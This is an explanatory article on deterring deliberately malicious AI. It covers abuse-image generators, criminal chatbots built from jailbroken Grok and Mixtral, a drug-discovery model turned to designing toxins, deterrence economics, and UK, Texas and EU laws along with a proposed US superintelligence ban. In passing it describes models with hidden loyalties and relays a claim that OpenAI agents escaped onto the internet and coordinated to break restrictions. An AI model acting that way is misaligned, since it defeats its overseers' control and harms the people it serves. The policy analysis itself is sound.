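# Deterring the deliberate development of malicious AI: legal sanctions, professional norms and institutional design

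## What deliberately malicious AI is, and what it means to deter it

Malicious AI is AI that someone has deliberately built, trained or adapted to cause harm. The term covers image generators for producing child sexual abuse material, chatbots sold to criminals, and models with a hidden loyalty, meaning a concealed tendency to serve one person or group against other users. Deterring malicious AI means giving the people who might build it a reason not to. Legislatures can threaten them with prison, colleagues can refuse to work with them, and companies can divide the work so that nobody can tamper with a model alone and unseen. Governments can also pressure other governments whose agencies build malicious AI. Lawyers, engineers and security scholars disagree about which of these measures work, whether existing criminal law already does enough, and whether a new rule can take effect before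 the practice it forbids becomes normal.

Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016) first stated the problem clearly in *Unethical Research*. They observed that hundreds of papers dealt with making AI safe but, to their knowledge, none dealt with machines designed to be dangerous. They distinguished harm that a designer intends from harm that a designer causes by mistake, and thought intended harm could be much more serious. They were mainly concerned with superhuman machines, whereas the systems people have since built to cause harm are mostly ordinary image and language models adapted for that purpose.

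### What the term leaves out

Much of the harm people do with AI falls outside the definition of deliberately malicious AI. A fraudster who has an ordinary chatbot polish a phishing email is misusing a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task, most of them harmless. The developer had no harmful aim, and the fraudster did not alter the model. A purpose-built harmful system, by contrast, has harm as its main function. Banning such a system would affect honest people little, while banning the general-purpose model would affect everyone who uses it for homework or spreadsheets.

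Deliberately malicious AI also does not include accidents, in which an engineer's mistake in the design or code, or a hardware failure, causes a system meant to be useful to do damage.

Harmful behaviour is harder to classify when nobody intended it and no single fault explains it. In *A Criminology of Machines*, Campedelli (2025) distinguishes "maliciously aligned" systems from "unplanned emergent deviance" in groups of interacting AI agents. In a maliciously aligned system, people build a criminal aim into the design, training data or manner of deployment. The system then does what they wanted, and investigators can trace responsibility to a developer, a gang or a state agency. Emergent deviance arises between agents whose designers all had harmless aims. For instance, pricing algorithms in the German petrol market learned to keep prices at collusive levels without any explicit human intent.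 The threat of punishment can do little to deter such harm, because nobody made a decision that the threat might have changed.

The hard cases mostly involve adapting existing models. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) write in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, a study of cybercrime forums, that almost nobody in the criminal underground can develop an advanced model, so builders there rework existing ones. They distinguish this specialist reworking from harm that a public product allows "out of the box". Their example is xAI's chatbot Grok, whose image generator people used in early 2026 to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. Someone who reworks a model for abuse has built malicious AI. A company that releases a permissive product may be reckless, but the product is malicious AI only if the company wanted the harm, which outsiders can rarely establish.

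### Abuse imagery, criminal chatbots and toxic molecules

Child sexual abuse imagery is the case with the firmest numbers. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that finds such imagery online and works to remove it, assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025, according to its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). The growth continued in 2026, with the charity identifying 6,310 images in the first half of the year, against 4,512 in all of 2025, according to Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). These figures count only what analysts found, and they give little idea of how many people build the generators, since one model can produce any number of images. Some builders train their models on photographs of real abuse, which wrongs the survivors again even before the models are used.

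Chatbots for criminals are a stranger case, because it is doubtful that they do much. The best known, WormGPT, appeared in June 2023 and was built on a freely available language model. It closed after the journalist Brian Krebs identified its creator, according to The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*, and other sellers took over the name. They typically charge €60 to €100 a month or about €550 a year, and some will set up a private copy for €5,000. The security firm Cato Networks examined two later products and found that they were adaptations of Grok and of Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral AI.

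Buyers of malicious AI tools seem to get little for their money. Hughes and colleagues collected 97,895 forum threads that touched on AI, all started between November 2022 and December 2025, and read about 3,200 of them closely. They found many people asking for free access but no significant evidence of anyone succeeding with the tools. People who claimed to have developed one such product conceded that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". Successful users might keep quiet, however, and the finding applies to the models of those years. A weak product still counts as malicious AI, because the definition depends on the builder's intent.

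Developers who mean no harm can still produce an alarming result. The organisers of an arms control conference in Switzerland invited a drug developer, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, to speak about how others could misuse AI for drug discovery. While preparing the talk, the company redirected its own software towards toxic molecules. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) recounts that the software generated 40,000 of them within hours, including a nerve agent. The company published the result in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as a warning, with co-authors who included Filippa Lentzos of King's. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review of cancer-drug research, notes that the study showed how easily someone can redirect such a model, but not that the molecules are as poisonous as the software predicted, because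 nobody synthesised or tested them.

This is close to the purest form of dual use, the property of a technology that serves both harmless and harmful ends. For a few hours the company held something a poisoner would have wanted, and only the company's purpose set it apart from a poisoner. This is why some laws rely heavily on an intent requirement, a rule that a person is guilty only if prosecutors prove a specified purpose or state of mind.

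### Who might build it

Pistono and Yampolskiy list people and organizations that might deliberately build malicious AI. The list includes militaries seeking dominance, governments that want to control people or bring down other governments, and corporations seeking a monopoly. It also includes hackers, criminals, doomsday cults, would-be world rulers, people who want to die, and people who want their names in the history books. The remaining groups are people who deny that AI is risky and abandon caution to prove it, and AI safety researchers who might build something dangerous to justify their funding. Pistono and Yampolskiy call the list very far from comprehensive, and they do not estimate how common each kind of builder is.

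Ten years on, the list looks uneven. It includes people who deny the risk and skip the precautions, but they are careless rather than malicious. Militaries are hard to classify because an army that orders a targeting system wants it to harm somebody, and most governments consider that lawful. Anyone drafting a rule against malicious AI therefore has to decide whose harm counts. The list also has no obvious place for the builders in the cases above. It describes criminals as people who want to use a machine to avoid blame, whereas the sellers of WormGPT and its imitators were small traders who wanted subscription income, and the makers of abuse imagery want the imagery.

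Campedelli points out that until recently only well-funded organisations could afford to train the leading models, and warns that small, cheap language models could let mid-level criminal groups, or even individuals, carry out elaborate schemes.

### Four stages at which to act

Malicious AI goes from idea to harm in four stages. Building means training or adapting the system. Distributing means passing it to others, whether by sale, gift or publication. Deploying means running it where people can reach it. Using means drawing harmful output from it and acting on that output. With a criminal chatbot, one person may adapt the model, advertise it on a forum and keep it running on a server, while a customer uses it to write a phishing email.

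The IWF's *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* asks for European law to ban instruction manuals and models tuned to produce abuse imagery, as well as making, possessing and sharing the imagery. Recent laws in the United Kingdom, Texas and the European Union also cover AI systems themselves, in different ways.

The stage at which deterrence can work depends partly on who holds the model. Vitaly Simonovich of Cato Networks told The Record that xAI could in theory spot the criminal products that run on Grok and cut off their access, though he expected criminals to keep trying to evade this. Mistral's Mixtral is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters, so Mistral cannot cut off criminals who host it themselves.

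According to King's College London, Lentzos and her co-authors recommended that universities teach science and computing students about misuse, that developers offer models through a controlled interface, and that authorities run a hotline for reporting anyone developing toxic molecules for non-therapeutic ends. They also noted that many firms synthesise chemicals to order with few checks, a step that would turn a computed molecule into a real one.

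Early action prevents more harm but relies on weaker evidence. Investigators who find a partly trained model can rarely tell what it is for. They can easily tell once it has harmed someone, but by then many people may have obtained it.

### Punishment and denial

The theory of deterrence developed around armies and nuclear weapons. *Beyond deterrence* (2023) gives the traditional definition as persuading an aggressor not to act because the costs or risks would outweigh the benefits. Deterrence by punishment does this by threatening a penalty afterwards, while deterrence by denial makes the act harder to carry out or less likely to succeed. A paper from the Royal Australian Navy (2025) traces the idea of denial to the academic Glenn Snyder, who defined it in 1960.

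Swan's *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity* uses a parked car to explain denial. Cameras, an anti-theft device and an empty back seat lower what a thief expects to get and make him more likely to try an easier target. Denial can therefore move a crime elsewhere without preventing it. But a good lock, unlike a threat, also stops a thief who is not afraid.

Economists put the comparison into symbols. The economic approach to crime, which Becker set out in *Crime and Punishment* (1974), treats the offender as someone weighing a gamble. A law-and-economics reference work on FindLaw gives one version:

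E[U] = P · U(W − f) + (1 − P) · U(W + g)

W is the offender's present income, g the gain from the crime, f the penalty, P the probability of receiving it, and U how much the offender values a given income. The person commits the crime if E[U], the expected value of committing it, is higher than U(W), the value of not committing it. Strategists often use a rougher rule. In the encyclopedia article *Deterrence theory*, the rule is that the losses multiplied by their probability must exceed the benefits multiplied by theirs.

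For a builder of malicious AI it helps to pull the costs apart. Deterrence succeeds when

p · C + R + D > q · B

where p is the chance of punishment and C its cost to the builder, R is the loss of reputation, and D is the added difficulty of the work. On the other side, q is the chance that the project succeeds and B is what success would be worth, so that q · B is the expected gain. All of these are the builder's own estimates. A penalty that he has never heard of adds nothing to the left-hand side.

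Three kinds of measure can help deter a programmer who is thinking of selling a chatbot to fraudsters. Laws can expose him to punishment. Norms, the shared expectations that people enforce through conscience, reputation or exclusion rather than through courts, can put his reputation at risk. Institutional design, which means arranging who may do what, who must hear about it and who can object, can make his plan harder to carry out and less likely to succeed.

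| Term | Before | Measure | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment (p · C) | 5% × 400,000 = 20,000 | Law: police double the chance of conviction | 10% × 400,000 = 40,000 |
| Reputation (R) | 10,000 | Norms: employers shun people who do such work | 30,000 |
| Difficulty (D) | 20,000 | Institutions: hosting companies check their customers | 40,000 |
| Expected gain (q · B) | 50% × 200,000 = 100,000 | Institutions: the same checks shut down more projects | 40% × 200,000 = 80,000 |

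At the start, his costs are 50,000 and his expected gain is 100,000, so he goes ahead. No single measure stops him. Law alone raises his costs to 70,000, as do norms alone. The institutional checks alone also raise them to 70,000, and reduce his expected gain to 80,000. Law and norms together raise his costs to 90,000, which is still less than the gain of 100,000. Combining either with the checks is enough to stop him, because his costs are then 90,000 and his expected gain is only 80,000. These figures are invented, and a different set would give a different ranking, but in real cases too, barriers can deter both by adding work and by lowering the odds of success.

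In this calculation, doubling the penalty would have the same effect as doubling the chance of conviction. Evidence is needed to show whether real offenders respond equally to severity (how heavy a punishment is) and certainty (how likely it is).

For some builders the punishment term is close to zero, whatever penalty the law sets. Someone who intends to die, or a cult that hopes to end the world, has little to fear from a later prison sentence, so C is near zero. For a programmer protected by a state, p is near zero, and his employers may reward him for the work. With punishment removed and every other measure in the table left in place, costs of 70,000 remain against a gain of 80,000, so the project goes ahead. The remaining options are denial and, in the programmer's case, pressure on the government that protects him. An anonymous seller on a forum falls somewhere in between, because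 he would mind prison very much but may not expect to go there.

### Competitive dynamics and lock-in

These quantities also depend on what others do. Competitive dynamics are the pressure on firms or states to drop a restraint because rivals might not keep it. A defence ministry that suspects a rival of building an AI weapon will count the danger of falling behind as part of B, so its expected gain rises even though its own project has not changed. Reputation also becomes a weaker deterrent, since it is hard to shame one firm for what all its competitors do. Criminal sellers also compete. After WormGPT closed, FraudGPT, EvilGPT and several new WormGPTs came on the market, and its customers could buy from them instead.

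Lock-in is the point after which a practice is too entrenched or too profitable for rules to reverse at acceptable cost. Often this happens because the practice has become easier. Offenders once needed several tools to make abuse imagery, but the IWF reports that single applications now do the job with minimal effort and no technical expertise. Nobody can recall an open-weight model from people who have already downloaded it.

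Some harmful practices never get that far. Hughes and colleagues describe the criminal underground as much harsher for new technology than the lawful market, with no outside investors and no institutions to protect an invention until it is profitable. They note that many experiments there fail before they reach any scale. Legislatures may therefore have much more time to act against some trades than others. Abuse imagery was spreading fast by 2026, while few buyers would yet vouch for the criminal chatbots of 2023 to 2025.

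## Laws that punish building AI for a harmful purpose

In May 2026 it was a crime in Britain to make, keep or share an AI-generated image of child sexual abuse, but the models that offenders had tuned to produce such images were legal. The UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* described this gap. Offenders were training ordinary image models further on abuse imagery or on the likeness of a particular child, then selling the results to other offenders at significant profit. The United Kingdom, Texas and the European Union now have laws aimed at AI systems built for harm, but only the British law lets a court punish a builder who has not yet released anything.

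### The case for punishing the maker

The main argument for a law that covers the model as well as the images it produces is that one arrest can prevent many offences. Suppose one person tunes a model and sells it to a thousand others, who can each run it at home on a computer with no internet connection. If the law covers only the images, police have to find all thousand customers. A law that covers the model lets police arrest the seller before the first sale, which can prevent all the customers' offences. An arrest after the sale does less, because the customers keep their copies, but it still stops updates, support and further sales.

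Makers can also be easier to find than users. A seller has to advertise, take payments and answer complaints, all of which leave traces. Krebs could identify WormGPT's creator, whereas its customers only had to pay and keep quiet. Makers are harder to find when they hide well or give their work away. According to the factsheet, the Internet Watch Foundation found an anonymous webpage with links to models made in the likeness of 128 named victims of abuse.

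Training a model on photographs of real abuse is also a wrong in itself, and it is hard to do by accident, because the developer has to collect the pictures, run the training and check that the output is what they wanted. A jury can infer a purpose from those steps much more safely than from a single request to a general chatbot.

The case for pursuing makers is strongest when a few skilled people supply many unskilled ones. If software makes tuning so easy that each offender does it himself, police must again look for thousands of people, and the new offence mostly adds a second charge against the same defendants. Even then, it would let police charge someone whose computer holds a tuned model but no images.

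### Two British offences

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds a new offence to the Sexual Offences Act 2003 for England and Wales. A person commits it by making or adapting a "thing" for use in creating child sexual abuse images, or by possessing, supplying or offering to supply one. A thing can be a program, information in electronic form or a service, so the offence can cover a downloadable model, a small file that adapts somebody else's model, or a website that runs the model for customers. It also covers things for "facilitating" the creation of images, which includes tools that perform only part of the process. Parallel sections create similar offences in Northern Ireland and Scotland. The Scottish offence covers only photographs and images that look like photographs, while the others also cover some drawings and cartoons.

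The maximum sentence is five years in prison. An offender in England and Wales who receives at least 12 months also goes on the sex offenders register. The offence also covers work that British citizens and companies do abroad. The section removes a defence that the Modern Slavery Act 2015 gives to trafficking victims, so someone forced by a gang to build a generator cannot rely on it.

Most of the defences protect people who come across a generator rather than people who build one. Someone who possesses a generator has a defence if he proves that it arrived unrequested and that he did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Someone who possesses or supplies one has a defence if he proves that he neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. Makers can use neither defence. Other defences cover making, but only for people working to prevent, detect or investigate crime, the intelligence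 services, and Ofcom, the communications regulator. Ministers can also authorise other organisations to hold generators for safety testing. Internet companies are not liable for merely carrying the data, or for hosting a generator they did not know about if they remove it promptly once they know.

If a company commits the offence, any director, manager, secretary or similar officer who consented to it or connived at it is also guilty. A company cannot be imprisoned, but the prospect of five years in prison may deter a director who would be willing to let the company pay a fine. Another section of the Act makes a company guilty when a senior manager commits any offence while acting within their actual or apparent authority, as Tang explains in *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026). *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a briefing for police forces by the law firm DWF, listed that reform in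 July among those still to take effect.

The state of mind that section 72 requires of the maker depends almost entirely on the words "for use". Parliament was more explicit elsewhere in the Act. A new offence of running abuse websites, which can extend to writing code for one, applies only to people who intend to facilitate child sexual abuse. Courts may well read a similar requirement into section 72. The government also assures developers in its factsheet that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and that its targets are people who optimise models for abuse, but this is policy and not part of the Act. A company with a general image model would have to argue that it never made the model for abuse, and it would probably succeed.

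The offence in section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* did not take effect when the Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, because ministers set the starting date for most of the Act by regulation. In late August the official online text still marked the section as "prospective", with no date set. Until ministers bring it into force, nobody can commit the offence, and the five-year maximum sentence can deter only developers who expect it to take effect.

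The Act's offence on nudification tools, which make fake nude pictures of real people, took effect much sooner, on 29 June 2026. Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a generator of "purported intimate images". The maximum sentence is three years in prison, and possession alone is not an offence. The Home Office published guidance for police, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), in mid-October.

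For nudification tools, Parliament did specify whose view of the purpose counts. A person makes a tool for this use if a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think that they do. Marketing a product as a fashion assistant therefore gives the seller little protection if the product does hardly anything except remove clothes from photographs.

A maker can defend himself by proving that he took all reasonable steps to stop people using the tool without the consent of the person shown. Because consent matters only to this defence, the offence's basic wording also covers a tool for making such pictures with everyone's agreement, and its maker has to prove that his precautions were adequate. This burden is heavier than the one section 72 places on the developer of a general model, but it suits a nudification tool, which has some consensual uses, unlike an abuse-image generator.

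### Texas and its intent tests

Texas relies on civil penalties instead of prison. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), chapter 552 of the state's Business and Commerce Code, took effect on 1 January 2026. It forbids developing AI systems for several harmful purposes, but what the attorney general has to prove depends on the purpose.

| What the system is for | State of mind required |
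|---|---|
| Getting people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes | The person "intentionally aims" to incite or encourage this |
| Infringing constitutional rights | This is the "sole intent" |
| Unlawful discrimination | Intent to discriminate; unequal results alone are not enough |
| Child sexual abuse images or illegal sexual deepfakes | Producing or distributing them, or helping to, is the "sole intent" |
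| Sexual conversation in which the system imitates a child | The person develops or distributes such a system intentionally |

The word "sole" could make a case much harder to prove. A developer whose app produces sexual deepfakes can say that he also meant it for harmless portraits, and the attorney general then has to show that he did not. The developer might also say that he only wanted money, though a court would probably treat that as his reason for building the app rather than a second use for it. Oddly, the attorney general therefore has a harder case to prove against the builder of an abuse-image generator than against the builder of a chatbot that imitates a child in sexual conversation.

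The ban on encouraging crime fits criminal chatbots poorly. A chatbot that writes a phishing email for a man who has already decided to send one is helping him, but this probably does not count as inciting or encouraging him.

Only the attorney general can enforce the chapter, and victims cannot sue under it. State agencies can suspend a licence or add a penalty of up to $100,000, but only against people they license who have been found in violation, and only if the attorney general recommends it. When a consumer complains through the attorney general's website, the attorney general may open an investigation and demand information about the system, including its purpose, the type of data used to train it, its known limitations and its safeguards.

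On finding a violation, the attorney general must notify the person in writing and wait 60 days. If in that time the person cures the violation, documents how he did so and changes his internal policies to prevent a repeat, the attorney general cannot bring an action at all. Otherwise a court can impose:

- $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation that it considers curable;
- $80,000 to $200,000 for each violation that it considers uncurable;
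- $2,000 to $40,000 for each day that a violation continues.

The court can also order the person to stop.

Other provisions also favour the developer. Courts presume that he used reasonable care unless the attorney general shows otherwise. He is not liable for another person's forbidden use of his system, or for a violation he discovers through his own testing or feedback from others. These rules make more sense for an honest company that wants to correct a mistake than for someone who meant to do harm from the start.

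The attorney general also cannot collect a penalty for a system that nobody has deployed, even though the chapter forbids development. A builder whose finished generator is discovered before anyone deploys it therefore owes no penalty. The attorney general could perhaps still seek a court order against the builder, because the bar applies only to penalties. The Texas Penal Code, which the chapter cites, covers the images themselves.

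### What a Texas penalty might cost a seller

Consider a seller who faces the top penalty of $200,000 for one uncurable violation. If the chance of enforcement is one in ten, his expected cost is

0.1 × $200,000 = $20,000

Suppose, for illustration, that he sells a sexual deepfake app to 200 subscribers at $80 a month, close to what sellers of criminal chatbots charge. His revenue is $16,000 a month, or $192,000 a year. The expected penalty is less than six weeks of revenue. The expected value of a single penalty would exceed a year's revenue only if the chance of enforcement were above 96%.

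Daily penalties can change this result, depending on the rates the court sets. Suppose the violation continues for 43 days. At the highest rates, the total penalty is $200,000 + 43 × $40,000 = $1.92 million, and with a one-in-ten chance of paying it, the expected cost is $192,000, equal to all of the assumed revenue. At the lowest rates, the total is $80,000 + 43 × $2,000 = $166,000, and the expected cost is $16,600, or about one month's revenue.

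A seller whose violation is curable is even better off, because he can keep selling until the notice arrives and for most of the 60 days after it, then shut the app down and pay nothing. At the assumed price, he would take in up to $32,000 in those two months, and the chapter does not provide for confiscating profits.

The calculation leaves out the seller's running costs, his legal fees and any criminal charges. The one-in-ten chance is also an assumption, and an anonymous seller in another country may think his chances of escaping are much better.

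### The European bans

The European Union regulates the release and use of harmful systems but leaves their development largely unregulated. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two prohibitions to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists the AI practices that the Union bans outright. The prohibitions have applied since 2 December 2026 and cover systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate material showing an identifiable person without their consent. Nobody may place such a system on the market, put it into service or use it for these ends. According to the regulation's explanatory recitals, the ban should not stop companies from developing the technical ability to generate images.

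A provider, roughly the person or company that brings a system to market, breaks the rule by releasing a system intended to make the forbidden material. It also breaks the rule, regardless of intent, if the system it releases foreseeably and reproducibly makes such material and lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

The rule on safeguards is the most original part of these laws because it covers permissive products like Grok. Outsiders can rarely prove that a company wanted sexualised images, but they can test whether simple requests produce them. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) notes that the European Commission and regulators in Britain and Ireland have opened formal investigations into AI-generated sexualised images, including Grok's. The firm advises makers of image, video and audio models to filter their training data and screen requests and outputs.

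Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. A provider has to allow for foreseeable attempts to get round them, but only those that need no "significant technical modification". Retraining an open-weight model on abuse pictures is presumably a significant modification, so the company that released the original would not be responsible for the retrained model, but a person who retrained and released it would. A provider's duties after learning of misuse also depend on how it released the system. For instance, a company that runs its model on its own website may have to track misuse and report it.

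The ban on use applies only to people who deliberately use a system to make the forbidden material. The AI Act also excludes people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, so national criminal law governs cases such as someone making these images alone at home.

Ireland supported the bans during the negotiations but asked for careful drafting to avoid unintended consequences (Council of the European Union, 2026). The final recitals list many uses that stay lawful, including cartoonish pictures, virtual clothes fitting with the person's consent, medical images, and edits to an existing intimate picture that expose nothing more. The ban on abuse material allows defences under national law for police work and for authorised testing of whether a system breaks the rule. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended act, also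 shows the general exemption for systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research.

The maximum fine under the AI Act is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could pay €700 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is whichever figure is lower, so a nudification business with a turnover of €1 million would face at most €70,000. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the new regulation extends tailored caps to somewhat larger companies with fewer than 750 employees. The companies that face the largest fines are therefore the least likely to build malicious AI on purpose, although their missing safeguards may well do the most damage.

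Member states can still prosecute the same conduct under criminal law, as long as they do not punish anyone twice for it.

The regulation that added these bans also loosened other parts of the AI Act. EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups, criticises the regulation in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) for delaying the main duties on high-risk AI systems until December 2027 in many cases and August 2028 in others.

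### The laws compared

| | UK: abuse-image generators | UK: nudification tools | Texas | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage reached | Making, adapting, possessing, supplying | Making, adapting, supplying | Developing, distributing, deploying; no penalty before deployment | Release, putting into service, use |
| Mental element | Made "for use" in creating the images | Purpose as a reasonable person would see it | Ranges from intent to "sole intent" | Intended purpose, or none if safeguards are missing |
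| Persons covered | Anyone, including company officers who consent or connive | Anyone, including company officers who consent or connive | Developers, distributors and deployers; some rules bind only public bodies | Providers and professional users |
| Maximum sanction | 5 years in prison | 3 years in prison | $200,000 per violation, plus $40,000 a day | €35 million or 7% of turnover; the lower figure for smaller companies |
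| Main exemptions | Crime prevention, intelligence services, Ofcom, authorised testing | Crime prevention, intelligence services, Ofcom; all reasonable steps against use without consent | Cure within 60 days, violations found by own testing, misuse by others | Defences under national law, testing, consent, scientific research |
| In force | No date set as of late August 2026 | Since 29 June 2026 | Since 1 January 2026 | Since 2 December 2026 |

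Of these laws, the British offences apply at the earliest stage and are the only ones that carry prison terms, but they cover very few kinds of system. All of the laws focus mainly on sexual imagery. Texas also covers self-harm, violence, crime and discrimination, but a careful builder may be able to avoid meeting its legal tests.

None of these provisions clearly covers a model with a hidden loyalty to one person. Chatbots built for crime mostly fall under older laws that do not mention AI. Britain's Fraud Act 2006, for instance, punishes people who make or adapt articles knowing or intending that they will be used in fraud. The maximum sentence is ten years, twice the maximum for building an abuse-image generator.

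### The dual-use objection and the reply from weapons law

Laws that depend on a builder's purpose are hard to apply to general-purpose models. Nobody can find a purpose by examining a model's parameters. The same image model can draw anatomy for a textbook, make lawful pornography for adults and produce images of abuse, and its developer may have had none of these uses in mind.

Laws that punish a harmful purpose can be too lenient or too harsh. If they require proof of a single harmful intent, as Texas does for deepfakes, a guilty builder needs only a plausible second use to escape conviction. If they let courts infer the purpose from circumstances and require the maker to prove that he took precautions, as Britain does for nudification tools, an honest builder with poor records may struggle to clear himself.

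Arms-control lawyers faced the same difficulty long before AI. Chlorine purifies drinking water, but the German army used it as a weapon in the First World War. Banning chlorine would have stopped waterworks from using it, and no list of banned substances could keep up with chemists who invent new poisons. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 relies instead on a general purpose criterion, a rule that forbids materials according to the purpose people hold them for. Any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine or research, and the types and quantities held fit that purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 contains a similar rule for germs and toxins.

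The United States turned the biological rule into two crimes in section 175 of title 18 of the US Code. Knowingly developing or possessing a biological agent for use as a weapon carries up to life in prison. Knowingly possessing an agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies carries up to ten years. For the lesser crime, prosecutors have to show that the agent had no reasonable peaceful purpose, but not that the person planned to hurt anyone, which is usually harder to prove.

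Dual use does not by itself make a law based on purpose unworkable, and the same reasoning applies well to AI systems built to cause harm. A model tuned to produce sexual images of a named child has no ordinary use, and the few people with good reason to hold one, such as police officers, can have a specific exemption. Investigators can also look for evidence of its purpose in the training pictures, the file names, the advertisement and the customers. Section 72 already works much like the biological weapons statute, since it defines a generator by what someone made it for and then lists who may have one.

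The reply does not work well for general-purpose models. Weapons law relies heavily on quantity. A laboratory may need a few milligrams of a toxin, but no peaceful purpose requires a hundred kilograms. Quantity has no equivalent in software, because anyone with one copy of a model can make a thousand more. The type of model does not help much either, since a fraudster can have the same ordinary open-weight model on his laptop as a student who has an innocent reason for using it.

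Purposes can also change much faster with software. A chemist who turns from pesticides to nerve agents usually needs new ingredients and equipment, and suppliers may notice. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals needed only hours to repurpose its drug-discovery software to design poisons, though making any of them would still have required ingredients and equipment, and suppliers might have noticed.

Wording as broad as that of the chemical weapons treaty can also cover people it was not meant for. In *Bond v. United States*, federal prosecutors used the American law that implements the treaty to charge a woman who had spread irritant chemicals on the car and letterbox of her husband's lover. The victim suffered a minor burn on her thumb. In 2014 the Supreme Court held that the law did not apply to such a case. A statute against possessing an AI model for a harmful purpose would give prosecutors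 far more opportunities to bring similar charges, because very many people use AI models and some do so out of spite.

For general-purpose models, the European rule on safeguards looks more workable because regulators can test safeguards directly, whereas they have to infer a developer's purpose. Its drawback is that it penalises carelessness as well as malice. It also depends on the developer releasing the model, since someone who intends harm and keeps a model private will never submit it for testing.

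## Proposals to ban dangerous AI whatever the builder's motive

Some politicians and campaigners want to ban the most powerful AI systems whatever the builder's motive, as American law bans possession of the smallpox virus. Under section 175c of title 18 of the US Code, prosecutors have to prove that the holder of the virus acted knowingly, but not that he planned to hurt anyone. The sentence runs from 25 years to life, and the only exemption is for work under the authority of the health secretary. For most other germs, American law depends on the holder's purpose.

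### The case for disregarding motive

A builder can hide his motive much more easily than what his system does. Suppose an engineer gives his company's model a hidden loyalty to himself. If a colleague finds the unusual training data, the engineer can call it a mistake or an experiment, and a prosecutor who has to prove his purpose may have little evidence. Under a ban on dangerous capabilities, the prosecutor could test the model and show the jury the results. This helps only if the tests find the capability, which the builder may also have tried to hide.

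Even if the builder of a dangerous system means well, thieves may copy it, or new owners with worse intentions may take over the company. Criminals mostly rework models that lawful firms have built, so they are unlikely to have a model that can design a pathogen unless a firm builds one first.

AI can be dangerous even when its developer has no bad motive. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, says OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have acknowledged that their systems escaped control and hacked into other companies' systems. In one case, according to the office, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet on their own and coordinated to break the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. A law that requires a harmful purpose would not apply to a developer in that position.

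### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. As Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill would ban building or deploying systems that outperform humans in most cognitive domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on "advanced" systems, meaning those trained with at least 10^25 arithmetic operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has its staff and rules in place. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems.

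The ban also covers systems well short of superintelligence. Under the bill, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine. The bill defines these as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions others, including the ability to deceive humans, modify the system's own functions, or help someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Deployment includes use inside the company, so a developer could not avoid the ban by keeping a model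 private.

Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that normally means forced dissolution.

The bill disregards motive, but it does not punish pure accidents. According to Reason, its criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations. In criminal law, recklessness normally means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Prosecutors would therefore need to show only that a developer knew he might well be building a forbidden system and carried on without good reason, not that he wanted to build one.

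The new department would monitor leading AI systems from development onwards and supervise both the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence. It would also work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence.

According to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, the bill (S. 5493) is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, although several current employees of AI companies endorsed it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. If it has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Casar said in November that he wanted the next Congress to pass a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds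 better AI.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons law

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that Sanders and Casar released before the bill, describes the bill's 20-year maximum sentence as "similar to existing penalties related to unlawfully developing nuclear weapons". The main American statute, the Atomic Energy Act, is much harsher. Anyone who knowingly takes part in developing an atomic weapon without authority faces at least 25 years in prison and possibly life. A closer match is section 832 of title 18, which sets a maximum of 20 years for helping the nuclear weapons programme of a foreign terrorist power.

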